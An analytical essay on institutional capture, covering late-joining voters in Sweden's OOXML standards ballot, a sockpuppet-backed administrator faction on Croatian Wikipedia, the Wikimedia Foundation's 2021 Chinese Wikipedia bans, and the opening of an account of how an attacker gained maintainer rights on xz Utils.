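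Fifteen participating members voted no in all, so by his count only one of the eleven newcomers did. If the other ten all voted yes, the original members voted 14 to 7 against the format, with nine abstaining, which is 33% support compared with the official 53%. If three of the ten abstained, support among the original members was 42% (10 of 24). The late upgrades thus seem to have raised the result considerably, though not to two-thirds.

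The newcomers may have mattered more in the second ballot. If 32 participating members again cast votes, 75% means 24 in favour and 8 against. Without ten supportive newcomers, the count would be 14 of 22, or 64%, just under the two-thirds threshold. If the eleventh newcomer still voted no and is also excluded, it would be 14 of 21, exactly two-thirds. This estimate relies on one informal count and on guesses about how the newcomers voted, so it cannot prove that they decided the outcome. It also does not show why countries upgraded, since some may have done so simply because the ballot caught their attention.

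### The Swedish vote

Most national bodies settle their position in a committee of interested companies and organisations, and entry to some of these committees was easy. Members of the Swedish Standards Institute (SIS) had discussed the format for six months, and most people expected them to reject it. IDM's *Controversy Mars Swedish OOXML Vote* reported, from the accounts of voting members, that the number of voters grew from 9 to 34 in the last two weeks. It counted 23 new companies, all of them certified Microsoft partners, and all 23 voted yes. Of the original nine members, six voted no and three abstained. (These figures leave two newcomers over, which may be because, as an SIS spokeswoman said, "Both sides joined very late".)

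Joining was cheap for a small company, at about $2,300. According to The Local's *Microsoft accused of buying Swedish votes* (2007), that covered a membership fee of 2,000 kronor and another 15,000 to enter the working group. Seven yes votes, enough to outnumber the six noes, would have cost about $16,000, and all 23 entries roughly $52,000. The rules did not stop anyone from joining at the last minute.

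Then an email emerged in which a Microsoft employee in Sweden had asked two partners to take part. According to Microsoft's *Open XML*, the employee told the partners they would have to pay the fee themselves, but also mentioned marketing activities and extra support. The company said that the employee told both partners within hours to disregard the email, that local managers informed SIS, and that the episode did not affect the vote.

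SIS annulled the result that week and abstained in the ISO ballot. BetaNews' *Swedish Standards Vote on OOXML Declared Invalid, SIS to Abstain* (2007) noted three conflicting accounts of why. The official reason, according to Linux Pro Magazine's *Swedish OpenXML Vote Declared Invalid*, was that one participant had cast two votes, when SIS rules allowed each enterprise only one. SIS therefore never ruled on whether the influx itself was improper. The annulment did not change the international result. With a Swedish yes, 18 of 70 votes (25.7%) would still have been against, and the proposal would also have failed the other test by a wide margin.

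Jason Matusow, Microsoft's director of corporate standards, argued that the institute's rules allowed joining at the last minute and that both supporters and opponents had done it. The institute's spokeswoman agreed that the rules allowed it. Matusow also pointed out that IBM had lobbied its own Swedish partners to vote against the format, as Neowin's *Swedes invalidate OOXML vote over fraud allegations* reported.

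The email is good evidence that one employee offered an inducement to two companies, but it does not show that Microsoft paid the other 21. A firm that earns its living from Microsoft's software has its own reason to want the format approved. Still, 23 Microsoft partners joined within two weeks and voted the same way, which looks like an organised effort, and a Microsoft manager publicly confirmed that the company had asked Swedish partners for support. The episode resembles Boston, but the scale was different, the entrants were firms instead of individuals, and nobody has shown who paid.

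### How the second vote passed

The national bodies had attached about 3,500 comments to their first votes, which came to just over 1,000 issues after Ecma and the committee removed duplicates. Delegates met in Geneva for five days in February 2008 and discussed the issues that national bodies had prioritized, such as accessibility and date formats. They voted on the rest, roughly four-fifths of the proposed responses, without discussion. National bodies then had 30 days to change their votes.

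Enough national bodies changed their votes to yes for Office Open XML to be approved. ISO said the revisions had met their objections. Critics blamed pressure and poor procedure, and events in some countries lend them some support. In Norway, the technical committee had grown from six or seven members to about 30. Its longstanding members all wanted to keep the country's no vote, as did most of the enlarged committee, but the national body's staff changed it to yes. Thirteen of the committee's 23 remaining members resigned that October, 12 of them with links to the open-source movement. In Poland, according to a local Linux activist, the national body annulled one committee's rejection and gave the question to another committee, which approved the format.

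Neither outcome required packed meetings. Whoever decides which committee votes, or what effect its vote has, can overrule a majority that no outsider has tampered with.

Brazil, India, South Africa and Venezuela appealed, mainly over the Geneva meeting, although three of the four had approved the method of voting on undiscussed items there. The heads of ISO and IEC advised that the process had followed the rules. In August 2008 the two bodies announced that the appeals had not won enough support (NISO, *ISO/IEC reject the appeals against OOXML*, 2008), and the standard came out that November. A British court had already refused to review the UK's yes vote, finding no arguable breach of procedure. After the appeals failed, officials and open-source advocates from six developing countries, including three of the four appellants, said they would no longer treat an ISO standard as automatically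 valid for government use.

### What the bodies changed

The fire protection association amended its rules to prevent a repeat of the Boston vote. SIS changed its procedure so that a member must take part in the work before it can vote. A company that wants to sway a vote can still join early and attend a few meetings.

ISO and IEC changed less. The German standards institute, which had voted yes, found no serious breach of the rules but concluded that the fast-track procedure needed amending. A JTC 1 working group then recommended principles for future ballot meetings that largely matched what had happened in Geneva. The standards lawyer Andy Updegrove, whose firm represented the consortium behind OpenDocument, complained that the recommendations in effect approved the meeting's conduct.

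Voting by organisation instead of by individual might only partly have prevented what Allied did. Its executives, its employees and the sales director's wife would have had a single vote between them. But Allied also brought sales agents and the agents' employees. If the agents were separate businesses, each business would have kept a vote, and a manufacturer with enough agents could still have controlled a block of votes.

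In the Swedish case, SIS already gave each enterprise one vote, but 23 separate enterprises joined. The rule gave the institute grounds to annul the vote because one participant had voted twice, but it did not keep out the partners. To limit their influence, a body would have to count companies that depend on the same supplier as one interest and cap that interest's share of the votes. A cap of one-third would have cut the 23 partners to four votes among the 13 cast with the original nine, so the six noes would have won. However, somebody would have to decide which companies belong together, and firms that share a supplier may honestly disagree.

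Rules against late joining can also exclude a proposal's opponents. In Germany, according to press reports, the national committee turned away two organisations that applied at the last minute, one of them Deutsche Telekom. Both opposed Microsoft's format.

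## Croatian Wikipedia under a small group of administrators, 2011–2020

The administrators who controlled Croatian Wikipedia from about 2011 to 2020 wanted to run the institution, whereas the steel makers in Boston and the Microsoft partners in Sweden each wanted to win a single vote. The administrators decided who could edit and how the encyclopaedia described Croatia's past, and editors who objected had no local procedure for removing them.

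### How a language edition governs itself

Wikipedia has more than 300 language editions, which share software and a few principles, such as neutrality, known as the Five Pillars. Each edition's volunteers decide almost everything else. They write and enforce their own policies and choose their own leaders. *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (Kharazian, Starbird and Hill, 2023) calls the central authority above them "incredibly thin". It consists mainly of stewards, who are elected volunteers with special rights across all editions, and the staff of the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs the site. The staff rarely intervene in local matters.

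An edition's editors normally vote on who becomes an administrator. Two smaller groups hold more sensitive powers. Bureaucrats can appoint and dismiss administrators, and checkusers can see the IP addresses behind accounts, which helps them detect sockpuppets. A faction that controls both groups can choose the administrators, and nobody else in the edition can check whether the votes for them were genuine.

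Day to day, only local rules limit these powers. English Wikipedia has written policies for reversing an administrator's action and for removing abusive administrators. They allow blocks to prevent damage but not "to punish users". A steward who mainly edited a medium-sized edition told Kharazian and colleagues that any member there could start a process that ends with an administrator standing for re-election. Newer and smaller editions often have no such procedure, because the two or three people who run them know each other well and see no need for one.

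### How the group took hold

Croatian Wikipedia opened in February 2003. Its founding editors became much less active between 2005 and 2007, and a second generation of administrators took over. Most of what outsiders know about how that generation worked comes from interviews by Kharazian and colleagues, who did not name its two leading members. For a time, one of the two was "practically the only active bureaucrat", according to a founder of Serbian Wikipedia. The other, according to a steward, built a personality cult and set up private channels on Discord and Telegram. This administrator also installed friendly administrators and two checkusers, one of whom later fabricated technical data to defend against accusations.

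Private coordination is common on Wikipedia, and the steward thought some of it legitimate, such as gathering evidence before bringing a case against someone. On Croatian Wikipedia, private channels replaced public discussion. A former editor described a small group that settled its position in private and then presented it to everyone else as unanimous.

Elections did not remove the group because it rigged them with sockpuppets. Registering a sockpuppet takes time but no money, whereas an entrant in the earlier charity cases paid $25 for a vote. The edition averaged 181 active editors a month from 2016, so a few dozen false accounts could probably have decided a vote.

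The Foundation's later inquiry concluded that the group consisted of "real-life friends, ideological sympathisers, and political allies", according to The Record's *Wikimedia bans admin of Wikipedia Croatia for pushing radical right agendas*. No published account shows that an outside organisation sent or directed them, and they rose through the edition's own ranks after its founders drifted away. The episode was therefore clearly factional capture. It is doubtful that it was also entryism, although the sockpuppets did let the same few people join repeatedly.

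### Blocks, reversions and the Jasenovac article

The group's administrators blocked people who criticised them or made edits that did not fit their politics. One editor recalled an administrator citing a policy against hate speech to block someone who had pointed out the edition's far-right bias. Another, who wrote about LGBT topics, found that administrators followed the edits through the log of recent changes and repeatedly deleted them over points of language or style. A third said that administrators were quick to declare a critic a bot. Croatian Wikipedia had no written blocking policy that anyone could use to check these decisions. An editor who had been there since 2005 described "admins who behave like medieval lords, and we are basically serfs", and said the administrators feared only that another administrator might object.

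The best-known result is the article on Jasenovac, a Second World War concentration camp run by the Ustaše. The Ustaše were the fascist movement that ruled the Independent State of Croatia, a Nazi puppet state. The Jasenovac Memorial Site has counted more than 83,000 Serbs, Jews, Roma and anti-fascists whom they killed at the camp. The count appears in FSTDT's *Historical revisionists on Croatian Wikipedia*, a repost of a 2018 article from the news site Balkan Insight.

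The English, German, French and Spanish Wikipedias called Jasenovac a concentration and extermination camp. Between 2017 and 2020 the Croatian article called it a "collection and labor camp", terms the Croatian far right also uses. The label was misleading because, although inmates did forced labour there, their captors used the labour to weaken and kill them. The article also gave the much lower death tolls of known Holocaust deniers the same weight as the work of academic historians. Several Croatian historians told Balkan Insight that they did not consider the edition a reliable source, and Milekić (2018), in *Croatian-language Wikipedia*, described it as an incubator of right-wing radicalism.

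Smallbones (2021) reported in *Croatian Wikipedia* that the administrators also played down the United Nations war-crimes convictions of Croatians from the wars of the 1990s. The article appeared in *The Signpost*, a newsletter written by Wikipedia's volunteers.

### How volunteers from outside removed the group

Editors had complained since about 2007 and journalists since 2010. The people they accused controlled who was blocked from editing Croatian Wikipedia, so the complainants went to Meta-Wiki, where volunteers from all the editions coordinate. Anyone there can open a "request for comment", a public discussion of a problem. Volunteers opened at least three about Croatian Wikipedia, including one in 2013 that warned of far-right propaganda. The group stayed in control for seven years despite these discussions.

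In November 2020, volunteers banned the administrator Kubura from every Wikimedia project after a request accused him of inserting disinformation and using sockpuppets. The Record's headline attributes the ban to the Foundation. Blablubbs, a volunteer who joined the discussion, described an "army of socks" and said the whitewashing of history and the crackdown on dissent were both reasons to help. By the end of 2020, volunteers had removed many of the group's administrators and banned the worst offenders.

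The evidence of sockpuppets was probably decisive, though none of these sources tests that explanation. A volunteer who reads no Croatian cannot easily judge whether an article on Jasenovac is fair, but anyone with access to the technical data can see that one person operates many accounts. Labour's inquiry into Militant used similar evidence when it counted the group's staff.

The edition recovered slowly. Editors who had left began to return and rewrite articles. One contributor told Kharazian and colleagues that the new administrators had welcomed an article on Croatia's minority languages, which would have been "impossible" before. A newer administrator said that fighting vandalism still took up much of the time needed for writing rules.

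### The 2021 assessment

The Wikimedia Foundation started planning an inquiry while the vote on Kubura was still under way, and later published the *Croatian WP Disinformation Assessment*, a 61-page report dated 14 June 2021. It was written anonymously by an outside expert, a native speaker who had long studied organised disinformation. The expert found that "ideologically driven users" had dominated the edition and called the result "project capture", by analogy with the capture of a state by private interests. The group had deflected complaints by relativising facts and by discrediting and bullying critics.

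The assessment partly blamed a 2003 decision to create separate national editions of Wikipedia. Croatian, Serbian, Bosnian and Montenegrin are mutually intelligible, and linguists often treat them as national standards of one language. Before the split, they shared a single edition, called Serbo-Croatian. The expert argued that editors then sorted themselves by political outlook, so the new editions lost the variety of views that normally forces compromise on an article.

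It recommended that the Croatian community continue rebuilding its local governance, with outside oversight where necessary; that the community choose administrators jointly with the other editions in the language; and that the editions consider merging again. The expert also warned that the banned administrators might return under new names and recapture the project.

Requests for comment had failed and there was no adequate alternative, which the expert called a "significant weakness" in both the global community and the Foundation. Jan Eissfeldt, who led the Foundation's trust and safety work, told Smallbones that the Foundation "did not adequately understand some of the unique risks", in particular those of dividing a shared language among national editions. Smallbones credited the volunteers with the rescue and said they had worked on it for ten years with little help from the Foundation.

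### Why Croatian and not Serbian Wikipedia

The split among editions cannot be the whole explanation, because it also produced the Serbian and Bosnian editions. Kharazian and colleagues at the University of Washington set out to explain why the editions differed. Between April and October 2022 they interviewed 15 people, 14 by video, for an average of 67 minutes, and one by email. Five interviewees worked mainly on Croatian Wikipedia, four worked mainly on Serbian Wikipedia, five had roles across editions, such as steward or Foundation employee, and one edited mainly in English. The researchers used grounded theory, coding the transcripts line by line, grouping the codes into themes and building their explanation from those themes. This method generates hypotheses but does not test them.

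They also collected basic figures on the four editions. The last two rows are monthly averages since 2016.

| | Serbo-Croatian | Serbian | Croatian | Bosnian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opened | January 2002 | February 2003 | February 2003 | December 2002 |
| Articles | 457,000 | 662,000 | 213,000 | 90,000 |
| Active editors | 40 | 318 | 181 | 44 |
| Readers' devices | 2 million | 4 million | 4 million | 1 million |

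Kharazian and colleagues argue that people try to capture an edition only if it has a large audience and a community that cares about the national story. The Croatian and Serbian editions had both, but Serbo-Croatian Wikipedia did not, since hardly anyone calls their language by that name and search engines favour the national editions. One Serbian editor called it "a place for outcasts", and others described it as the calmest of the four editions.

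National feeling seems to matter more here than audience. Serbo-Croatian Wikipedia had about 50,000 devices for each active editor, compared with about 22,000 for Croatian Wikipedia and 12,600 for Serbian. It would have been the best target for a faction that only wanted to reach the most readers with the fewest opponents, but nobody is known to have tried to capture it.

A founder of Serbian Wikipedia said that in its early days anyone who stayed and edited for a month became an administrator, and after two months a bureaucrat. This brought in people of differing politics before any faction could keep others out. One editor described the split between liberals and right-wingers as "really like 50-50", and another said the mixture had helped when disputes got out of hand. Kharazian and colleagues connect this with earlier research that found politically mixed groups of editors write better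 articles on politics and science than like-minded groups do.

On Croatian Wikipedia, newcomers could gain authority only through personal ties with the second generation of administrators. Many editors found the site hostile and left, so fewer people remained to notice abuse or vote against it.

Serbian Wikipedia relied more on formal rules than on personal ties. It had written procedures for appointing and removing administrators, and a detailed blocking policy. To vote for an administrator, a user needed an account that had been active for at least three months and a minimum number of recent edits. As of June 2021, Croatian Wikipedia's page on administrators gave no procedure for removing one, though it quoted Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's co-founder, discouraging people from treating administrators as all-powerful.

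Serbian Wikipedia also worked alongside Wikimedia Serbia, a registered nonprofit that does not control article content. Interviewees thought that the nonprofit's outreach and education work attracted a wider range of volunteers and that its public profile made a quiet takeover harder. Croatian Wikipedia never developed comparable projects or partnerships.

In Kharazian and colleagues' model, editions worth capturing are at highest risk if they have both closed authority and personal organisation. The risk is medium if they have only one of these weaknesses, and lowest if authority is open and organisation formal.

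### How much two editions can prove

Croatian and Serbian Wikipedia are fairly well matched for comparison. They opened in the same month, run on the same software, reach similar audiences, and share a language and a recent war. But Serbian Wikipedia had both protections and Croatian Wikipedia had neither, so the comparison cannot show which one mattered or whether either would have been enough alone. No case supports the medium-risk part of the model.

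It is also hard to tell whether missing rules allowed the capture or resulted from it. Croatian Wikipedia's page on administrators was written after a decade in which the people in charge had reason not to write a removal procedure. In October 2022, two years after the group's removal, contributors were already reporting a much better atmosphere, but the edition was still debating a proposed blocking policy. New administrators evidently improved the edition before all its rules were in place, although the rules may matter more if another faction arrives.

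Luck may also have played a part. Croatian Wikipedia's founders withdrew within a few years and left very few people with bureaucrat powers. Serbian Wikipedia might have had a similar decade if its founders had lost interest in 2005.

Serbian Wikipedia's larger body of editors is a weak rival explanation because most of the difference reflects the number of speakers. Serbian Wikipedia had 137 more active editors a month than Croatian Wikipedia, but Serbian has about 7.3 million native speakers and Croatian about 4.9 million. At the Serbian rate per native speaker, Croatian Wikipedia would have had about 213 active editors instead of 181. The hostile atmosphere could therefore explain only a modest shortfall, though the average includes the years of recovery.

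Kharazian and colleagues acknowledge limits to their interviews. None of the three speaks the language fluently, so they interviewed in English and used machine translation to check the themes against the editions' own discussion pages. The people who agreed to talk mostly saw capture as a threat and were unusually interested in governance. Two former Croatian administrators whom others accused of leading the capture did not reply. Everyone interviewed also knew the outcome. A founder of Serbian Wikipedia supplied much of the account of what went wrong in the Croatian edition's early years, and people tend to remember their own project's founding kindly. One interviewee also misremembered which edition had the fewest readers, naming Serbo-Croatian Wikipedia when the researchers' own figures put the Bosnian edition last.

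The advice to be open early suits a project that nobody has yet thought of capturing. If a faction already wants the project, early openness could give it control, as the Sierra Club and Vashon Island cases make clear. Under Serbian Wikipedia's original practice, ten allies who registered together could all have become bureaucrats within two months, less time than a user later needed to qualify as a voter. The practice worked because the early arrivals happened to be a mixed group.

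Bri and Bayer (2024), reviewing the study for *The Signpost* in *Croatian takeover was enabled by "lack of bureaucratic openness"*, also criticised it for relying on a single capture and overlooking useful evidence from Chinese Wikipedia. Chinese speakers from the mainland, Hong Kong, Taiwan and Singapore decided early on to share one edition, with software that converts between their writing systems and a policy against writing from one region's point of view. Bri and Bayer wondered whether a similar arrangement could have restrained Croatian nationalism. Perhaps it could, but a shared edition can still be vulnerable, since the Foundation removed several Chinese Wikipedia administrators in 2021 over fears of infiltration.

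Other editions could provide a better test. Volunteers have reported similar patterns on the Azerbaijani, Japanese, Chechen and Hindi Wikipedias. The Azerbaijani complaint, the closest match, describes abusive blocks, sockpuppets, decisions made in private WhatsApp and Facebook groups, and revisionist articles on the Armenian genocide. The case ended in July 2019 with the removal of one administrator, though a steward conceded that the underlying problems remained. Kharazian and colleagues mention these editions but do not score them on the three conditions. Scoring them, along with a sample of editions with no such complaints, could show whether the model predicts anything.

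### Serbian Wikipedia since the study

The comparison depends on Serbian Wikipedia having escaped capture, which some editors disputed. One commented under Bri and Bayer's review that it "absolutely did not escape a similar fate". Kharazian and colleagues had acknowledged nationalist bias in all four editions, but claimed that only the Croatian one had lost control of its decision-making, dispute resolution and means of holding members to account.

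On 30 March 2026 the Foundation banned six prominent Serbian Wikipedia editors from all its projects (Bluerasberry, Bri and Oltrepier, 2026, *Six Serbian Wikipedia editors banned following controversy about political bias*). An earlier version of that article identifies three of the six as administrators, two of whom were also bureaucrats. Three more administrators then gave up their rights voluntarily. That April, Serbian Wikipedia had about ten active administrators for more than 700,000 articles.

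The Foundation gave no public reasons, as is usual with its bans. Serbian magazines had reported nationalist bias in articles on the Yugoslav wars and pro-government wording in articles on the country's anti-corruption protests, and much of the press treated the six as an ultranationalist faction. An anonymous user quoted in the magazine *Vreme* called the bans "a huge success for freedom of knowledge and opinion". An experienced Serbian editor told *The Signpost* that the six had no apparent connection with one another and included supporters and opponents of the government and people with little interest in politics.

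Without the Foundation's evidence, outsiders cannot tell whether the six worked together. If they did, the study's main example of a resilient edition had a faction among its bureaucrats despite its open start and extensive rules. If they did not, the study's distinction between a biased edition and a captured one stands, and the Foundation removed individuals for conduct that may have been unrelated to capture.

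Some Serbian editors drafted an open letter of protest, and others compared the bans unfavourably with Kubura's, which followed years of public complaints. A more patient commenter pointed out that the full report on Croatian Wikipedia had also appeared only in the summer after the ban. But in the Croatian case, volunteers had made the accusations in public and voted on them before anyone was banned.

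## The 2021 removals on Chinese Wikipedia

On 13 September 2021, the Wikimedia Foundation banned seven Chinese Wikipedia editors and removed the powers of 12 administrators. It did this without a public vote, unlike in the Croatian case, and did not publish its evidence.

The Chinese government blocked Chinese Wikipedia in 2015 and every other edition in 2019. Editors in mainland China can reach the site only through a VPN, which hides where a connection comes from. Wikipedia normally blocks edits made through VPNs, so these editors need an exemption from an administrator, and newcomers have to email an administrator to get an account. Mainland editors therefore depend on administrators far more than editors in Taiwan or Hong Kong do.

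### Wikimedians of Mainland China

Wikimedians of Mainland China formed in 2017 to teach newcomers to edit and to promote Wikipedia inside China. It claimed more than 280 members, according to The Record's *Wikimedia bans seven Chinese users citing "security risk"*. Yan (2019) reported in *Observations from the mainland* that a Beijing meetup in 2019 drew over 50 people. The Foundation never recognised the mainland group as an official user group, a status the Hong Kong group had.

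Some of its first opponents were other mainlanders. In Global Voices' *A veteran Hong Kong Wikipedia editor* (2021), an editor using the name Henry Kwong said the newcomers had bullied an older mainland group into silence. He said they began to dominate administrator elections in 2017, and that by 2019 editors known to be sceptical of Beijing were not winning any.

The main accusation about elections was canvassing, or recruiting chosen people to vote a particular way. A mainland editor interviewed in *Behind Chinese Wikipedia user ban* (Lam, 2021) said that members canvassed for one another and that friendly administrators lifted sanctions against them. A former editor quoted in Fast Company's *The war over Chinese Wikipedia is a warning for the open internet* described unusual spikes of sockpuppet votes for pro-Beijing candidates.

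The group replied that it could hardly have captured the edition, because only about a third of the editors came from the mainland and its members were only some of those. But a candidate for administrator needs 65% to 75% support, according to *Who Decides What Stays and Why* (Gao and Ji, 2026). If 100 other editors back a candidate, 34 opponents can keep support below 75%, and 54 can keep it below 65%. A disciplined minority can therefore block candidates, though it needs other editors' votes to elect its own.

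Kwong's account is consistent with such a veto. The Hong Kong outlet Stand News counted 38 administrators from the mainland and 38 from Taiwan, Hong Kong and Macau combined, according to the Wikipedia article *2021 Wikimedia Foundation actions on the Chinese Wikipedia*. Mainlanders thus held half the posts but made up about a third of the editors. This is also consistent with a veto, but it could have an innocent explanation, such as mainlanders volunteering more often for maintenance work.

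Opponents first tried Chinese Wikipedia's own procedures. In *Wikimedians of Mainland China were warned*, two Hong Kong editors, 1233 and Chan (2021), described repeated attempts to remove Techyan, a founding member of the group, as an administrator. They blamed canvassing for the failure of these attempts and said Techyan had avoided answering the complaints for over 180 days. The Foundation had withdrawn the edition's checkuser rights in 2018, so no local volunteer could investigate suspected sockpuppets.

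### Threats and an assault

In July 2021, during disputes over articles on the 2019 Hong Kong protests, screenshots from the group's chat room showed members discussing whether to report Hong Kong editors to the national security police. One message appeared under the name of the editor Walter Grassroot, who denied involvement, according to Hong Kong Free Press. Techyan also denied taking part. A leader of the Hong Kong user group told Fast Company that he knew of no police action as a result.

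Fast Company also reported that three members of the group beat up a fourth after a Beijing meetup in January 2018. The victim had told Taiwan's user group that Techyan planned to meet Foundation officials in San Francisco. He had also disclosed that police had questioned two members about a planned meetup. Techyan said he could barely remember the assault and rejected the Foundation's claims of physical harm.

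### What the Foundation did

In the weeks before the bans, the Foundation withdrew access to confidential data from volunteers on the Chinese and Persian Wikipedias. On 13 September, it announced the bans and demotions and warned 12 more users about canvassing. Six of the seven banned users and seven of the 12 demoted administrators belonged to the group, according to The Signpost's *New CEO, new board members, China bans* (2021).

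The Foundation had banned only 86 people since 2012, usually one at a time. In 2021, it removed about a third of the edition's active administrators, including four of the ten most active.

Maggie Dennis, the Foundation vice-president who announced the action, gave two main reasons. The first was that the editors had been coordinating to bias both the encyclopaedia and its positions of authority, which she called "community capture". The second was access to personal data. She said some people had won the community's trust in order to get that access, while others had become targets for extortion because they had it. Withdrawing data access mainly protected the people at risk of extortion, so losing it did not imply misconduct.

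Dennis also said that some users had suffered physical harm but gave no details. Lam reported that the Foundation linked the harm to the exposure of personal information, but Hong Kong Free Press reported that Dennis did not believe anyone's information had leaked.

### The objections

In The Signpost's *I've been desysopped*, one of the 12 demoted administrators wrote anonymously that he had never edited disputed articles and did not know what he had done wrong. When another asked for details, the Foundation replied that it would not explain its reasons for now and would not accept an appeal.

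He also objected that the Foundation was reopening elections held years earlier. Chinese Wikipedia had no guideline against canvassing until 2020, so some of the conduct broke no local rule when it happened. A commenter under his article thought the Foundation had demoted anyone whose election included irregular votes. If so, it may have punished people for votes they never asked for.

The administrator's next objection, that ordinary administrators cannot see personal data, is weaker. They cannot look up IP addresses, but he himself says that mainland newcomers had to email an administrator to get an account. An administrator who handled those requests would have known the email addresses of people evading the government's block.

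He also said that newcomers were waiting weeks for accounts because the administrators who handled their requests had gone. He expected the edition to become less neutral once it had almost no administrators who were comfortable with Beijing. An anonymous member of the group made the same complaint about neutrality in *Wikipedia’s neutrality ‘hugely impaired’ after ban on Chinese mainland users* (2021), an article in the Communist Party tabloid Global Times.

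The group published a 4,800-word reply under the title of a 1949 essay by Mao Zedong, *Cast Away Illusions, Prepare for Struggle*. The group said the Foundation had given no warning or hearing and had never asked whether its informants were political enemies with a motive to lie. It compared the canvassing charge to the claims that a US presidential election was rigged, and complained that the Foundation had never helped mainland editors with money or legal advice. The reply did not address the physical harm.

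The worry about informants has some basis. Fast Company reported that the Foundation had no fluent Mandarin speaker on its trust-and-safety staff during the investigation. Staff must have relied on translations or volunteers to interpret the evidence, and some of those volunteers may have been parties to the dispute.

### Whether secrecy was necessary

Defenders of the action argued that local measures had failed. 1233 and Chan listed earlier bans, failed removal votes and ignored complaints about abusive user pages, and concluded that the group had received plenty of warnings. *Reflections on the Chinese Wikipedia*, by 不爱思考得猪 (2021), a long-time editor from China, added that Wikipedia is a private site, so its owner may ban people without a democratic process. That argument supports the Foundation's right to act, but does not show that it chose the right people.

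The harassment that followed the bans supports the Foundation's decision not to name its informants. Within days, a military commentator with 5.7 million followers on the Chinese social network Weibo blamed the bans on a mainland editor living in the United States. He published the editor's name, his home address in China and a photograph. Commenters called for the editor to be murdered or his parents to be hunted down. Naming the informants would have put more people in this position.

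The Foundation could have protected witnesses without withholding everything. Votes on administrators were public at the time, and 1233 and Chan could point to a table of who had voted on Techyan's removal. The Foundation could have told each demoted administrator which votes it considered irregular without exposing an informant. It could also have let someone outside its staff review the confidential evidence. A case review committee can hear some appeals by banned users, but the demoted administrators had no appeal.

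Losing an administrator's powers is a smaller penalty than a ban, and Fast Company described the demotions as temporary, so they are easier to justify as a precaution when the evidence is incomplete. The permanent bans needed a higher standard of proof, and outsiders cannot judge whether the Foundation met it.

After the action, editors voted overwhelmingly to remove links to the group's websites. 1233 and Chan took this as proof of capture. The vote could equally suggest that the group never had majority support, although a veto and fear of retaliation could have kept the majority from acting. The mainland editor whom Lam interviewed felt that the Foundation had cured a disease but worried that its method was too radical for a self-governing community.

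### No proof of state direction

Nobody has shown that the Chinese government directed the group. Dennis said she had no information that would lead her to accuse the state, and later told Fast Company there was no evidence of government backing. According to The Next Web's *Why Wikimedia banned seven Chinese based editors for ‘infiltration’* (2021), the Foundation found that some editors had promoted China's aims as they interpreted them. The Foundation's use of the word "infiltration" nevertheless led many reporters and readers to suspect a state operation.

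不爱思考得猪 thought it implausible that none of the seven had links to the government, citing their angry reaction to the word and the Maoist title of their letter. Neither is evidence of orders from Beijing. In 2016, two Chinese media scholars recommended that the Party encourage and train people to become Wikipedia administrators, but that does not show that anyone did so. Techyan argued that the state could not plausibly have planted a third of the administrators, because each had to make at least 3,000 edits and win an election.

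Kwong offered a better explanation, that the pro-Beijing editors were sincere but censorship and the threat of arrest kept dissenting mainlanders away from the site. The government could thus influence the edition without instructing anyone. Fast Company suggested that Techyan and his colleagues had more personal motives, since they enjoyed their influence and defending Beijing's views helped them avoid official attention.

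There is some evidence that Chinese editors contacted the Chinese government after the bans. In October 2021 China was the only country to oppose the Foundation's application for observer status at the World Intellectual Property Organization, a United Nations agency. Voice of America saw a screenshot in which Walter Grassroot announced that Chinese editors had sent documents to China's embassy in Geneva. However, China had also blocked the application in 2020, so the documents probably did not determine its position.

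### Secret ballots

Chinese Wikipedia suspended administrator elections for three weeks while it looked for a safer method. In December 2021 it tested a secret ballot for which 2,639 users were initially eligible, according to *Carry out the zhwp trial admin voting decision elections on votewiki*, a page on Wikimedia Phabricator, where volunteers and staff organise technical work. It held its first real administrator election by secret ballot in May 2022. According to Phabricator, the edition had held eight secret ballots by April 2025: six rounds of administrator elections, one vote on removing an administrator and one election for an arbitration committee.

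Elections now take place twice a year. In the April 2025 round, only people who already qualified when nominations opened could vote. After the vote, scrutineers look for sockpuppets and strike out their ballots.

Ballot secrecy protects voters from retaliation and prevents a canvasser from checking how recruits voted, but it also hides the voting patterns that critics had used as evidence of canvassing. Mainland voters must use VPNs, which makes it harder for scrutineers to tell whether two accounts belong to the same person, a problem Foundation staff pointed out before the trial. Waiting for Foundation staff caused delays, so editors have since agreed to run the ballots locally, with scrutineers drawn from the volunteers trusted to hide sensitive material.

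### The rival encyclopaedia and the edition since

Wikipedia's licence lets anyone copy its articles, and the departed editors used them to start a rival, Qiuwen Baike. Readers in China can open it without a VPN, but it must obey government censors. In December 2021 Techyan told Fast Company that the site had 400,000 articles, mostly adapted from Chinese Wikipedia, and that more than 40 Chinese Wikipedia editors had joined. He also said he was negotiating with a large Chinese technology company, but two months later a subsidiary of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, denied rumours of a partnership. A company in the city of Wuxi now owns the site.

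The best recent evidence on Chinese Wikipedia itself is Gao and Ji's analysis of all 47,030 of its deletion discussions from 2020 to 2024. They classified editors by script, because people in mainland China write simplified characters and people in Taiwan and Hong Kong write traditional ones.

| | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in deletion discussions | 1,217 | 1,236 | 1,362 | 1,285 | 1,015 |
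| Activity by traditional-script editors per unit by simplified-script editors | 1.13 | 1.56 | 1.38 | 1.33 | 0.93 |

Participation rose in the year after the removals and then fell by 25%, so the removals did not cause an immediate collapse. By 2024 simplified-script editors were slightly more active than traditional-script editors, which counts against the claim that the Foundation had driven mainlanders out. The outcomes of deletion discussions did not consistently favor either side, but most of these discussions are about whether a person, film or place deserves an article. A political slant would be more likely to appear in the wording of articles about Hong Kong or Taiwan.

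The study also found that a small and shrinking number of people decide the outcomes, with a single editor making up to 89.9% of the substantive decisions in one year. The loss of a third of the active administrators may have contributed, but Gao and Ji did not test this. Because the edition now relies so heavily on very few volunteers, a faction would need to win over or replace only a handful of them to control what the edition deletes.

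## How an attacker became a maintainer of xz Utils

xz Utils is a free set of file-compression tools that almost every Linux system includes. Its only maintainer, Lasse Collin, decided by himself who would share his powers, whereas would-be administrators on Chinese Wikipedia had to win a vote. Between 2021 and 2024, someone using the name Jia Tan earned those powers by doing useful work. The same account then published versions of xz Utils containing a backdoor, a hidden way into other people's computers.

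### Earning authority by doing the work

Many open-source projects have no members, bylaws or ballots. Anyone may propose a change, called a patch, and someone who submits good patches for long enough may become a maintainer. New maintainers often get the right to accept changes first and the right to publish releases, the packaged versions that other people install, later. This system puts the code in the hands of people who understand it, and it lets a stranger with no money or connections become a maintainer. But sometimes a newcomer has to convince only one existing maintainer.

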